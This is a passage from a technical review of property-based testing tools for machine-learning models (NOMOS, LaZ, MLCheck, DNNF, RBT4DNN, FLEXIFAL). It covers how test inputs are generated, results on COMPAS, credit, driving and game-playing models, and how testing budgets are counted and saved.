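| Feature changed | Network, increase | Network, decrease | Tree, increase | Tree, decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
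| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Reoffended (no to yes, or yes to no) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reoffended violently (no to yes, or yes to no) | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The neural network's averages range from 0 to 619.7. Two of the twelve properties, those about adding misdemeanours and adding other crimes, account for about 95% of the network's violations. The decision tree, trained on the same dataset, never violated the misdemeanour rules but violated the two rules about prior offences far more often than the network did. A user who replaced one model with the other would have to rerun all the tests.

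When the harness added prior offences to the network's records, it found an average of 0.5 distinct violations per run. That is five over ten runs, counting a violation twice if two runs found it. At least five of the runs therefore found none, so someone who ran the harness once could easily have concluded that the network satisfied the property.

Violations were more common for the four hotel-review properties, which each had between 756 and 876 distinct violations, or 15% to 18% of the tests. LunarLander had the highest count. When the tests made the start harder, an average of 3,334.5 out of 5,000 were distinct violations, meaning that the policy landed more often from the harder start. When the tests made the start easier, the average was 124.5. As with the misdemeanour rules, the direction of the change probably explains much of the gap.

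Christakis and colleagues conclude that their framework finds bugs with "as few as 5000 tests per property", whereas fuzzers, which run ordinary software on generated inputs, often need millions. This comparison favors the framework, because fuzzers often look for crashes in programs that people have used and repaired for years. The models in this evaluation were new, and nobody had trained them to satisfy the properties. They were also small, with about 1,100 adjustable numbers in the COMPAS network and about 1.6 million in the speech model. The results show that the harnesses can find violations in such models, but not how often a carefully developed commercial model would fail.

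### How long the tests took

Running 5,000 tests took a few seconds for a decision tree and between 5 and 20 minutes for most neural networks. The game-playing policies took longer because each test requires 20 games, with runs of up to 2.5 hours for LunarLander and up to 13 hours for BipedalWalker.

The paper reports a total running time of about a day and a half for all the experiments on a machine with one graphics processor. At the stated speeds, that is roughly enough time to run each harness once. Ten runs of each, one after another, would take about two weeks, so anyone repeating the whole evaluation should probably allow two weeks.

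The times also vary between setups. According to the instructions for Rigorous-Software-Engineering's *LaZ*, the code for NOMOS's successor, a run of only 1,000 tests takes more than three hours for either game. For LunarLander, this is at least six times as long per test as in the 2023 paper, although the two papers list the same processor and graphics card. For COMPAS and the credit data, 1,000 tests take about 90 seconds, in line with the earlier times.

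### The six properties that nobody saw fail

Six properties had no violations in any model. Four of them cover two features, whether a person has reoffended and the size of a loan's instalments relative to income, with one property for each direction of change. Christakis and colleagues found that these features almost never affected the models' outputs. The models therefore satisfied the four properties trivially, as a model that refuses everybody would, because changing a feature that a model ignores can't move its decision in the wrong direction.

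A bank that expects high instalments to count against an applicant would probably want to know if the model ignores them, yet the harness reports 5,000 passes for such a model. The harness could expose the problem by also counting the tests in which the two outputs differed. A count of zero would mean that the tests had revealed nothing about the direction of the effect.

The other two properties are that the predicted risk should not rise when felonies are removed from a record, or when a record of violent reoffending is changed to show none. Both models violated the rules for the reverse changes, and over all inputs the rule for a change and the rule for its reverse are the same property. These results contradict the suggestion by Christakis and colleagues that the training data was enough to make the models satisfy the two properties.

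The removal harnesses started from real records and never reached these violations. The models therefore violate both properties as the paper words them in English, even though 50,000 tests per model found no violation of either. None of the six results without violations is good evidence that a model had learned the expected relationship.

### Generated or written by hand

A programmer could write the felony loop directly in one page of Python. Christakis and colleagues argue that writing such a program for every property would be tedious and error-prone, and that the programs would be hard to update. They report that the generated harnesses are 5.2 to 6.3 times as long as the specifications, not counting spaces.

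This measures the length of the text, which is at best a rough guide to effort. The evaluation didn't include any users, so it didn't measure how long programmers take to write the same property both ways or how many mistakes they make. NOMOS users also have to learn a new language, and they still need the helper functions, which may be the hardest part.

The comparison also assumes that a programmer would write out the whole loop for each property. A sensible programmer with 32 properties would write the loop once, as a function that takes a generator, a precondition and a postcondition. Each property would then need only those three parts, and its code might be about as short as a NOMOS specification. Libraries such as QuickCheck and Hypothesis already provide such a loop.

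The stronger argument for NOMOS is that every property goes through the same translator. All 32 harnesses therefore count tests and handle rejections in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. A programmer who wanted to cap rejections could change the translator and regenerate every harness. A shared Python function would offer the same advantage over 32 separate programs. However, an error in the translator affects every result.

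Isychev and colleagues later tested the same 32 properties with LaZ, which adds a check before each model call to see whether the harness can skip that call. A translator can insert these checks because it has the whole test as a syntax tree, including the user's block of Python. This would be much harder with an ordinary library function, which receives the block as finished code.

Enişer changed the rule for violations when he extended NOMOS to code translation. A language model can return several candidate translations of the same program, and one of them may be right even if the first is wrong. If each of k model calls returns N candidates, there are Nᵏ ways to choose one from each call, so two calls with three candidates each give nine combinations. The extended framework reports a violation only if every combination fails the postcondition.

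Enişer tested TransCoder, a model that translates between programming languages, on 38 properties for translation from Java to C++. With one candidate translation per call, the model violated 27 properties and had 8,663 distinct violations in total. With three candidates, it violated 20 properties and had 1,035 distinct violations. The model and the properties were the same, but the three-candidate tests recorded a violation only if no combination of candidates was acceptable. This criterion is useful for a programmer who will look through several translations, but less so for one who will use the first without checking it.

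## Where the test inputs come from

The `randInput` function in a harness determines which violations the harness can find. In the COMPAS tests, this function returned real records, and 50,000 tests per model missed violations that other tests found. Other tools get their inputs by solving formulas, searching, or generating images to specification. The table compares these sources.

| Source of inputs | Does the input meet the precondition? | Is it realistic? | Does it reach rare violations? | What does the tester need? |
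|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a dataset | Only if the specification builds it that way; otherwise the harness must reject some inputs | Mostly, until the test changes it | Seldom | The model's outputs and a dataset |
| Solving on a surrogate model | Always | Often not | Yes, where the surrogate is accurate | The model's outputs and a list of its features |
| Searching with scores or gradients | Always, if the precondition is a range for each feature | Depends on those ranges | Often | The model's output scores, or the network itself |
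| Generating from a description | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the description names the rare condition | The model's outputs, labelled images and an image generator |

### Drawing from a dataset

NOMOS picks a random item from a dataset of records, images, recordings or reviews. For the games, it picks a starting position from a pool that a fuzzer built beforehand. In both cases, the harness needs only outputs from the model.

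An item from a dataset describes a real person or thing, although the altered copy that the test makes may not. Tests built from a dataset can also miss violations. If one test in 10,000 would be a violation, a run of 5,000 tests has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. Some violations can't be found however long the run lasts. For example, a test that changes only the number of felonies can't produce a combination of age and other offences that nobody in the data has.

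A fuzzer usually keeps a new state if it differs from those already in its pool, so the pool is less tied to ordinary play and may include states that never come up in a real game.

### Solving on a surrogate model

Like Sharma and Wehrheim's monotonicity tester, MLCheck runs a solver on a surrogate model to find inputs that meet the precondition and are likely to break the postcondition.

Take the loan property again. MLCheck generates random applicants, calls the bank's model on each one and trains the surrogate on the answers. It doesn't need the bank's customer data for this, only a file that lists the features and classes. The user chooses between a decision tree and a small neural network as the surrogate. Suppose the result is a tree with these rules:

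- Below an income of 40 (in thousands), deny.
- From 40 up to 60, grant.
- From 60 upwards, grant to applicants with fewer than four children and deny the rest.

MLCheck then translates the tree into logic. Each node gets a variable that is true if the applicant's path goes through that node. The root's variable is always true. Any other node's variable is true exactly when its parent's variable is true and the condition on the branch between them holds. The leaf at the end of the path determines the class.

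The property compares two applicants, so MLCheck makes two copies of this formula and numbers the variables 1 and 2. It adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition:

income₁ < income₂ ∧ children₁ = children₂ ∧ class₁ = grant ∧ class₂ = deny

The solver, Z3, might return two applicants with four children each, one earning 45 and the other 70. The tree grants the first applicant a loan and denies the second.

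So far this is only a violation in the tree. MLCheck replays the pair on the bank's model. If that model also grants the first loan and denies the second, the pair is a real violation and MLCheck saves it. If the bank's model grants both, the tree was wrong about the applicant on 70. MLCheck adds that applicant to the tree's training data with the bank model's output, and retrains the tree after collecting several mismatches. To get more than one pair from the same tree, MLCheck adds conditions that exclude the pairs Z3 has already returned. It stops when it reaches a limit on the number of samples, which Sharma and colleagues set at 1,000.

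A neural network takes more work to encode. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the logical formula needs two cases for every unit. Multiplying real numbers slows the solver down, so MLCheck restricts the surrogate's weights to values between −10 and 10 with three decimal places. This may make the surrogate less accurate, but it can't produce a false violation, because MLCheck replays every candidate on the real model.

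The solver also removes the problem of direction that hid some of the COMPAS violations, because the rules for adding and removing felonies produce the same formula with the two people's names swapped.

However, the formula doesn't require applicants to be realistic, so the solver can return one aged 140 as easily as one aged 40. MLCheck has an option that keeps each feature between the lowest and highest values in the training data, but Sharma and colleagues switched it off for their experiments. Even with the option on, the solver could return a 20-year-old with fifteen years of work experience, since each value is possible by itself.

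### What MLCheck found

The first experiments tested individual fairness with respect to gender on two datasets, Adult (census records) and German Credit. Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with two specialised fairness testers. Symbolic Generation (SG) also runs a solver on a decision tree but considers only some of the tree's paths. Aequitas starts from random inputs and searches near any unfair ones it finds. The table shows the average number of unfair pairs over 20 runs. "Fair 1" and "Fair 2" are models trained with methods designed to prevent discrimination.

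| Model under test | MLCheck with tree | MLCheck with network | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: logistic regression | 102.3 | 65.2 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| Adult: decision tree | 214.0 | 64.3 | 225.5 | 112.0 |
| Adult: naive Bayes | 38.4 | 69.6 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Adult: random forest | 166.1 | 50.6 | 19.8 | 158.0 |
| Adult: Fair 1 | 0 | 5.7 | could not run | could not run |
| Adult: Fair 2 | 80.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
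| Credit: logistic regression | 144.7 | 78.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Credit: decision tree | 396.2 | 17.8 | 239.3 | 18.7 |
| Credit: naive Bayes | 3.0 | 39.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Credit: random forest | 154.6 | 69.4 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| Credit: Fair 1 | 0 | 19.9 | could not run | could not run |
| Credit: Fair 2 | 120.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In eight of the ten cases that every tool could handle, the better version of MLCheck found more unfair pairs than either rival. SG found more on the Credit random forest and the Adult decision tree, though its lead on the decision tree was smaller than the standard error of MLCheck's average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge only one exception, the random forest on Adult, but their own figures show MLCheck ahead there.

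A user doesn't know in advance which surrogate will work better. By itself, the tree version beat SG in seven of the ten cases, and the network version beat SG in five. The tree version also found no unfair pairs in either Fair 1 model, where the network version found some. Someone who had run only the tree version could have concluded that both models treated men and women alike.

The next experiments used models that sort things into categories such as person, actor and place, based on 50 numbers describing each thing. The properties were rules like "every actor is a person" and "no person is a place". Six datasets, two kinds of model and three properties gave 36 combinations. Hypothesis was the tool used for comparison.

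For the neural networks, both tools found violations in 12 of the 18 combinations, and MLCheck alone found them in another four. For the random forests, MLCheck found a violation in one of the 18 combinations, in a fifth of its runs, and Hypothesis found none. Neither tool found a violation in the remaining 19 combinations. The models may satisfy those properties, or both tools may have missed the violations. The researchers had no independent way to tell.

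The last experiments concerned trojan attacks, where a violation is an image that contains the hidden pattern but doesn't get the attacker's chosen label. Sharma and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels, which gives 100 features. They planted each attack by adding either 1,000 or 10,000 images with the pattern to the training data.

Hypothesis didn't complete a single test. Every run stopped with an error that it could not satisfy the assumptions, typically after about 40 minutes. The researchers suspect that 100 features were too many for it. The precondition is another likely cause, because it fixes the exact values of several pixels. If a pixel can take 256 values, a random image matches two given pixels about once in 65,500 attempts. A generator that wrote the required values into each image would have met the precondition every time, so the result is better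 evidence against filtering random images than against random testing.

As a substitute, the researchers wrote an adaptive random tester, which chooses each new image to be far from the previous ones. With 1,000 planted images, it found violations in 13 of the 16 combinations of pattern, target label and network design. MLCheck with a tree found violations in four, and never in more than a fifth of its runs. MLCheck with a network found violations in all 16 on every run, with both 1,000 and 10,000 planted images. The other two methods found none with 10,000.

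A solver is therefore only as good as the surrogate it works on, and a tree of simple comparisons poorly approximates a network that reads 100 pixels. Larger images are a problem for both versions. Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to struggle with images with several thousand features, which is still very small for a photograph.

### Searching with gradients

Someone who has the neural network's file can run the search on the network itself instead of on an imitation. Many algorithms, known as adversarial attacks, do this. An attack starts from an input such as a photograph and computes the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's outputs. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that favours a different label, and repeats. These attacks look for a change of label, but a user's property may concern something else.

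Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) show in *DNNV* how to convert other properties into a standard form. They developed the method for verification tools because each tool accepts only certain kinds of property. The conversion applies to properties that concern a single input and whose conditions are linear inequalities, such as "the first score is at most the second".

One of their examples is a network that labels pictures of clothing. The property is that if the network labels a picture as a coat, its score for "pullover" must not be lower than its score for "sneaker". The conversion has four steps:

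1. Negate the property. A violation is a picture for which "coat" has the highest score and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker".
2. If the negation has several alternatives joined by "or", make a separate problem of each one. Here there is only one.
3. Write the conditions on the outputs as a list of inequalities. With ten kinds of clothing, nine inequalities state that no other score is higher than the score for "coat", and a tenth states that "pullover" is below "sneaker".
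4. Attach two small layers to the end of the network. The first has one unit for each inequality. The unit outputs 0 if its inequality holds, and otherwise the amount by which it fails. The second layer has two outputs, the sum of those amounts and a constant 0.

Suppose the scores are 8 for "coat", 3 for "sneaker", 2 for "pullover" and less than 8 for everything else. All ten inequalities hold, so the sum is 0 and the picture is a violation. If "pullover" scored 5 instead, the tenth inequality would fail by 2 and the sum would be 2. The user's property now requires only that the first output of the extended network be greater than the second.

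Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the converted ones do. The proof assumes that computers store numbers with limited precision, so "less than b" means the same as "at most the next number below b". DNNV increased the number of working pairings of a verifier with a published set of test problems from 68 to 166, out of 223 possible.

The same three researchers also built DNNF, which uses such a reduction to look for violations instead of proofs. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that DNNF turns a property of the outputs into a set of local robustness problems, which adversarial attacks are designed to solve. In the clothing example, the attack would try to push the sum down to 0. One common attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along the gradient. Whenever a step leaves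 the permitted range of inputs, the attack moves the input back to the nearest permitted point, so the final input still meets the precondition.

For this to work on the loan property, which concerns two applicants, the tester would have to place two copies of the network side by side and treat the applicants as one long input. The model must also have useful gradients. A decision tree has none, because a tiny change in income usually has no effect and occasionally changes the whole decision.

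### Searching with output scores

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, use the property to guide their search, which needs only the model's output scores and no gradients. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

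Property 2, one of the ten, covers encounters in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In these encounters, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five. To find a violation, the search looks for inputs that raise this score. It draws 150 random inputs from the permitted ranges and stops if one violates the property. Otherwise it sorts the inputs by the score, picks one of the best inputs and one of the five features at random, and narrows that feature's range to cut off the low-scoring inputs. It then draws the next 150 inputs from the smaller region.

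In the researchers' example, a tiny network's output must stay below 15. The first input ranges from 4 to 6 and the second from 1 to 5. Three random samples give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. The highest output, 14, came from a sample with a first input of 6, so the search fixes the first input at 6 and samples again. It soon tries inputs of 6 and 5, which produce an output of 16 and violate the limit.

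On ACAS Xu, the search found a violation in every case where the verifier NNENUM had reported one, including 43 of the 45 networks for property 2. Das and Mohalik repeated each search 100 times, and not every attempt succeeded. They give detailed results only for cases where more than 90 attempts succeeded, which include 36 of those 43 networks. The average number of inputs needed in these cases ranged from 35 to about 70,000.

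It is hard to tell how much the steering helped, because the researchers compared the search's speed only with that of verifiers, not with random sampling. For 19 of the 36 networks, the search needed fewer than 150 inputs on average, so it often ended in its first round, before it had narrowed anything. Properties 3 and 4 each failed on three networks, and there the first random input was a violation. Random sampling would have done just as well in these cases. Steering probably matters for the networks that took thousands of inputs.

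Realism is less of a concern here than with loan applicants, because the inputs are five physical quantities and most combinations within the stated limits describe an encounter that could happen. Limits on each pixel value do very little to make pictures realistic, since almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise.

For rules about what a picture shows, a further problem is that nobody can write the preconditions as inequalities over pixels. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose a way to use gradients even for these rules. Their example is "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A network trained on road signs has probably learned to detect redness and octagons. Dankworth and Schwalbe would attach a small detector for each concept to the network's inner layers and combine the detectors' outputs with the final label into one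 number between 0 and 1. An attack can then push this number towards 0, which means "red", "octagonal" and "not a stop sign".

They prove that the set of final outputs that count as success is no larger than in an ordinary attack on the label, and they hypothesise that this will make the search more efficient. That doesn't follow from the proof, because a smaller set can also be harder to find. The detectors may also be wrong, so an attack could succeed by turning the sign grey in a way that still triggers the detector for red. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so the efficiency of the search and the reliability of the detectors are both open questions.

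### Generating from a description

The rule "if the car ahead is close and in the same lane, do not accelerate" has a precondition of this kind. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test this rule in *RBT4DNN* by generating pictures that satisfy the precondition. They derived the rule from a Virginia law against following other vehicles too closely, but made it less strict than the law. It applies only when the car ahead is within 10 metres, and it requires the model not to accelerate, but not to brake. Any violation of the rule is therefore also a violation of the law.

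The user writes the precondition with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane". A program then labels every training image with the terms that apply to it. For driving scenes from a simulator, it reads the terms from a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. For photographs, it gets them from another model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has feathers.

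The researchers then selected the images that met the whole precondition and used them to fine-tune Flux, an image generator with 12 billion adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on special data. They fine-tuned Flux separately for each requirement, which took 50 to 85 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. They then prompted the tuned generator with the precondition, ran the model under test on the resulting images and checked the postcondition. Prompting the original Flux was not enough because some of its driving scenes, though plausible, had the camera at the wrong height or cars coming towards the viewer.

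They wrote 23 requirements for four datasets and generated 1,000 images for each requirement, ten times over.

| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Tests that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 gets the label 7 | About 97% or more, except for thick 7s, which were below 90% |
| Faces | 6 | A person with glasses and a hat gets the label "eyeglasses" | Below 90% for four requirements |
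| Driving scenes | 7 | At a red or yellow light, the car slows down | Below 90% for three requirements, at least 99.7% for the rest |
| Animals | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs gets the label of some bird | 93.7% to 99.5% across three models |

The result for thick 7s shows the benefit of a targeted precondition. The digit model is 99.49% accurate on ordinary test images, and the researchers chose combinations that make up less than 1% of the data, so a random sample would contain few of them. The results for faces are less surprising, because that model is only about 90% accurate.

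Across the first three datasets, the generated images met their preconditions 91.9% of the time. The rate was 82.3% for driving scenes alone and 65% for the requirement about driving in the leftmost lane. Mozumder and colleagues measured these rates with classifiers they trained to recognise each glossary term, and some of the classifiers were poor. The one for wavy hair was right only 70.8% of the time, partly because of wrong labels in the dataset. The researchers also looked at a sample of the leftmost-lane images, and nearly all seemed correct, including most of the ones the classifiers had rejected.

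The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in these three datasets. A failure counts as a violation only if the image met the precondition, so the researchers inspected 30 failures by eye from each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%. They judged all 300 images to be realistic and estimated that the false positive rate was below 11.5%.

That rate understates the problem because it is a share of all tests, not of the reported failures. One driving requirement states that the car should accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of its tests failed. The researchers inspected 30 of these failures, and all were false because there was a vehicle within 10 metres, so the model may have been right not to accelerate. Yet the official rate for this requirement is only 11.3%. When the researchers removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25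 metres ahead from the generator's training data, one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false. Nobody has confirmed a violation of this requirement, so it shouldn't count towards the 17.

Other failures exposed problems in the requirements. The driving model often failed to slow down for a red light, but in the failures the researchers examined, the light was a long way down the road, so they suggest adding a distance to the rule. Among the animal pictures, more than a third of the failures were common to all three models. Many of these models' wrong answers were "daisy" or "cardoon", both large flowers, and one of the pictures showed a moth sitting on a daisy. A model that must choose one label for such a picture hasn't clearly made a mistake by answering "daisy".

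### Realism against reach

The generator's images look realistic because it learned from real or simulated ones, but it needs examples of a situation before it can produce more. For several requirements, the dataset contained fewer than 300 suitable images, which was still enough. If it contained none, the tester would have to rely on the original generator, which produces the wrong camera angles. A solver or gradient-based search can find a violation even in a part of the input space where no real example exists.

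How much an unrealistic violation matters depends on who chooses the inputs. An attacker can send a model any pixels, so an image of noise may be a valid counterexample to a security property. If a bank's model violates a property for a 140-year-old applicant, it handles age badly somewhere, but no real applicant will receive that decision. Targeted searches also can't be used to estimate how often customers will encounter a violation, because they favor inputs that are likely to cause one.

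Testers can make a search's inputs more realistic by adding conditions to the precondition, for example that nobody starts work before the age of 16. They can also take one input from a dataset and let the solver or the attack choose only a second input close to it. Both methods cover less of the input space, and both depend on someone knowing which combinations are impossible, which is easier for ages and incomes than for photographs.

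### Combining the sources

Kundu, Gon and Ray's tool FLEXIFAL combines surrogates with gradient search. It tests simulated machines, such as an automatic gearbox or a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, but its approach is close to MLCheck's. One version trains a neural network to imitate the simulator, attacks the network with DNNF or runs a verifier on it, and replays each candidate counterexample on the simulator. If the simulator does not reproduce the violation, the tool excludes that candidate and searches again.

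The other version uses a decision tree as the surrogate, which learns to predict how close each simulated run will come to breaking the rule. The tool finds the leaf whose runs are predicted to come closest and takes the conditions on the path to it, such as "the first angle is below 4.18". It then runs simulations with inputs sampled at random from those that meet the conditions.

Kundu and colleagues report that the tree version found violations in 33 of 37 test problems and the network version in 14. The comparison is a little unfair because the network version can't handle the kind of rule used in 13 of the problems. On the other 24, the tree version found violations in 23 and the network version in 14. The network version found a violation in the one problem the tree version missed, which involved the gearbox, but only in one run out of ten. The tree version is also faster, since training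 the networks took up to 4.3 hours each.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for a broader combination and reports no measurements. It proposes that large AI models suggest test scenarios and rules, and that separate programs check these suggestions wherever a formal check is possible. Formal constraints would guide the choice of tests, and any violations would be used to correct the verifier's assumptions. None of the experiments described here compares all four sources on the same model and property, so a tester choosing between them must rely on results from different models, properties and budgets.

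Once a search has located a bad region, finding further violations takes little extra computation. For the F-16, the tree version of FLEXIFAL needed 400 simulations and 513 seconds to find its first violation, and 500 simulations and 650 seconds to find 50. The extra 49 probably lie close to the first, so they may be of little help in estimating how many separate faults the system has.

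## How the testing budget is counted and spent

FLEXIFAL reports its results in simulations and seconds, while NOMOS stops after a set number of tests and MLCheck after a set number of samples. To compare two budgets, a tester must know what one unit of each includes.

### Tests, calls, samples, time and money

| Unit | What one unit is | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | One set of inputs that meets the precondition, with a verdict | The number of model calls behind the verdict |
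| Model call | One query to the model under test | Rejected candidates and the work of preparing inputs |
| Solver sample | One candidate violation from a solver | The solver's running time and the calls that trained the surrogate |
| Time | One second on a particular machine | The amount of testing done in that second |
| Money | One dollar of charges, for example from a company that sells access to a model | Work on the tester's own computer |

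Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests for each of their twelve COMPAS properties. Each test calls the model twice, so one run of all twelve takes 12 × 5,000 × 2 = 120,000 calls, which would cost $120 at a tenth of a cent per call. The two LunarLander properties take 10,000 tests in total, but each test plays 20 games, so they require 200,000 games and many more calls to the policy.

The time per call varies even more. In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) test probabilistic models of network protocols and similar systems, and list evaluations and seconds separately. The testing phase made 171 exact evaluations in 0.04 seconds for a model with 9 states, and 179 in 27.7 seconds for one with 78,332 states.

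The right unit for comparing tools depends on what limits the tester. Someone who pays for each query should count model calls, including any used to train a surrogate, while someone who runs a small model on their own machine should measure time.

### How many tests it takes to find a violation

Let p be the violation rate, the probability that one randomly drawn test is a violation. A single test misses with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one violation is

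1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding a violation, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. A violation ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many tests to find.

| Violation rate p | Tests for a 95% chance | Model calls, at two per test | Chance with 5,000 tests |
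|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 | 39% |

The formula assumes that p stays the same from test to test. This is reasonable when a harness draws records at random, but not when a search uses earlier results to choose the next input. The rate also depends on the input source, and it is 0 if the harness can't generate any violating input.

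Suppose a model violates each of twelve properties at a rate of 0.1%, and the tester runs 2,995 independent tests per property. The tester has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation of any given property, but the chance of doing so for all twelve is only 0.95¹², or about 54%. Raising that to 95% would take about 5,455 tests per property.

### Skipping calls that can't change the verdict

A tester can run more tests in the same time by calling the model fewer times in each one. In the loan example, a "deny" at 50,000 already makes the test pass, so the second call is unnecessary. LaZ, Isychev and colleagues' extension of NOMOS, detects such cases automatically.

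The harness that LaZ generates has a check before each model call. The check writes a short program representing the rest of the test, in four steps:

1. It replaces every remaining model call with an unknown value from the range that the user declared in the `returns` statement.
2. It removes variables that no longer matter, such as the starting positions in LunarLander.
3. It sets the other variables to their current values.
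4. It adds two claims, one that the postcondition holds and one that it fails.

LaZ passes this program to MOPSA, an existing analyser, which tries to prove each claim for every possible combination of the unknown values. If it proves either claim, the verdict is certain, and LaZ skips the remaining calls. If it proves neither, LaZ makes the next call and checks again.

MOPSA's method here is interval analysis, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each variable can take. In LunarLander, the policy alternates between the harder and the easier start, and it must win at least as many of its ten games from the easier one (`o1 <= o2`). Isychev and colleagues describe a test in which the policy has played 15 games and the 16th is about to begin:

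| Start | Wins so far | Games left | Possible final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (o1) | 6 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| Easier (o2) | 2 | 3 | 2 to 5 |

Even if the policy wins all three remaining games from the easier start, o2 reaches only 5, and o1 is already 6. The postcondition must fail, so LaZ skips the last five games and records a violation.

The 15th game must have been a win from the harder start, because LaZ would have stopped one game earlier if o1 had already been 6. Before the 15th game, the policy had 5 wins from the harder start and could still reach 5 from the easier one, which would have satisfied the postcondition.

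A tester who stops early learns that the policy did worse from the easier start, but not the final score. Ranking violations by the size of the gap would require playing the remaining games.

### What happens if the declared range is wrong

LaZ's verdicts are reliable only if the declared range includes every value the function can return. For example, the range would be too narrow if the user of the felony property, `d1 <= d2`, declared it as 0 to 1 when the model's outputs run from 0 to 2.

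If the model outputs 2 for the original record, LaZ treats the second output as certain to be lower and reports a violation without making the second call. The model might have output 2 again, which would have passed. The same mistake can hide a violation. If LaZ calls the model on the altered record first and gets 1, it rules out a higher score for the original and records a pass, although the original might have scored 2.

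A range that is too wide makes the analyser less certain, so LaZ skips fewer calls, but the verdicts stay correct. The `returns` statement accepts only whole numbers, although a user can number the items in any fixed list of outputs. The statement is of little use for a language model that writes free text, unless other code first sorts the answers into categories.

A skipped call must also have no side effects that later code depends on. For example, if each game drew its own seed from a shared random number generator, skipping five games would change the random numbers in the next test. The LunarLander specification for LaZ avoids this by drawing all ten seeds before the first game, whereas the earlier NOMOS version drew each one inside the loop.

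### Choosing which call to make first

The order of the calls affects how many LaZ can skip. In the felony property, if LaZ calls the model on the original record first, a low-risk output settles the test, because no output can be lower. A high-risk output settles it if the altered record goes first. The better order depends on which of these outputs is more common, which the user may not know in advance.

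LaZ therefore splits the first 10% of the tests equally among all the orders, then uses the fastest order for the rest of the run. If the running times differ by less than 10%, it chooses the order that skipped more calls. The trial tests count towards the budget, so the only loss is the extra time spent on slower orders.

There are m! ways to order m call statements, so two statements have 2 orders and five have 120. In a run of 1,000 tests, the 100 trial tests could not cover all 120. LunarLander avoids this problem despite its 20 games, because its loop contains only two call statements, which LaZ swaps.

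Isychev and colleagues also tested a version that skips calls but always follows the order in the specification. It was 1% to 10% faster than the full version on 21 of their 32 specifications, where the trial phase gained nothing, and 4% to 46% slower on the other 11. The trial phase therefore adds little running time and protects against specifications that list the calls in a bad order.

### What LaZ saved

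Isychev and colleagues ran each of the 32 specifications with 1,000 tests and five random seeds, and LaZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS. LaZ ran 4% to 60% more tests per second on 31 specifications, and NOMOS was 2% faster on the other. LaZ's median gain across all 32 was 33%.

| Model | Model calls skipped | Share of testing time spent on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 34.2% | 5.0% |
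| COMPAS | 26.7% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 46.8% | 33.4% |
| Hotel reviews | 18.9% | 2.9% |
| Speech commands | 43.6% | 16.2% |
| LunarLander | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| BipedalWalker | 4.3% | 0.1% |

At the COMPAS rate, the 120,000 calls in the earlier example would fall to about 88,000.

For the two-call properties, LaZ can skip at most half the calls, since it always needs the first output. The digit model came close to this limit. In about 94% of its tests, the first output decided the verdict, usually because the model had labelled the sharp image correctly. When the first output alone decides the verdict for these properties, the test always passes. Counting the skipped calls therefore also gives the number of tests that could no longer fail after the first output, which NOMOS doesn't report. LaZ makes fewer calls for these uninformative tests but still counts them towards the budget.

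LaZ saved less in LunarLander, where it skipped about three of the 20 games per test, and in BipedalWalker, where it skipped fewer than one. When a policy does about equally well from both starts, the test result can stay undecided until the last game or two.

For the digit model, the analysis took about 21 seconds, a third of the testing time. LaZ stores each answer from the analyser and reuses it when the same situation recurs, which happened for at least 95% of the checks on every model. The credit models needed 4 new analyses per run on average, while the digit model needed about 45 because its ten possible outputs and ten possible labels produce more combinations. A run of 5,000 tests could reuse most of the same answers, so the share of time spent on analysis would probably be lower.

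Isychev and colleagues replaced the analyser with hand-written conditions that take almost no time to check, to see how much a faster analyser could help. Apart from two outliers, LaZ was within 10% of this ideal version.

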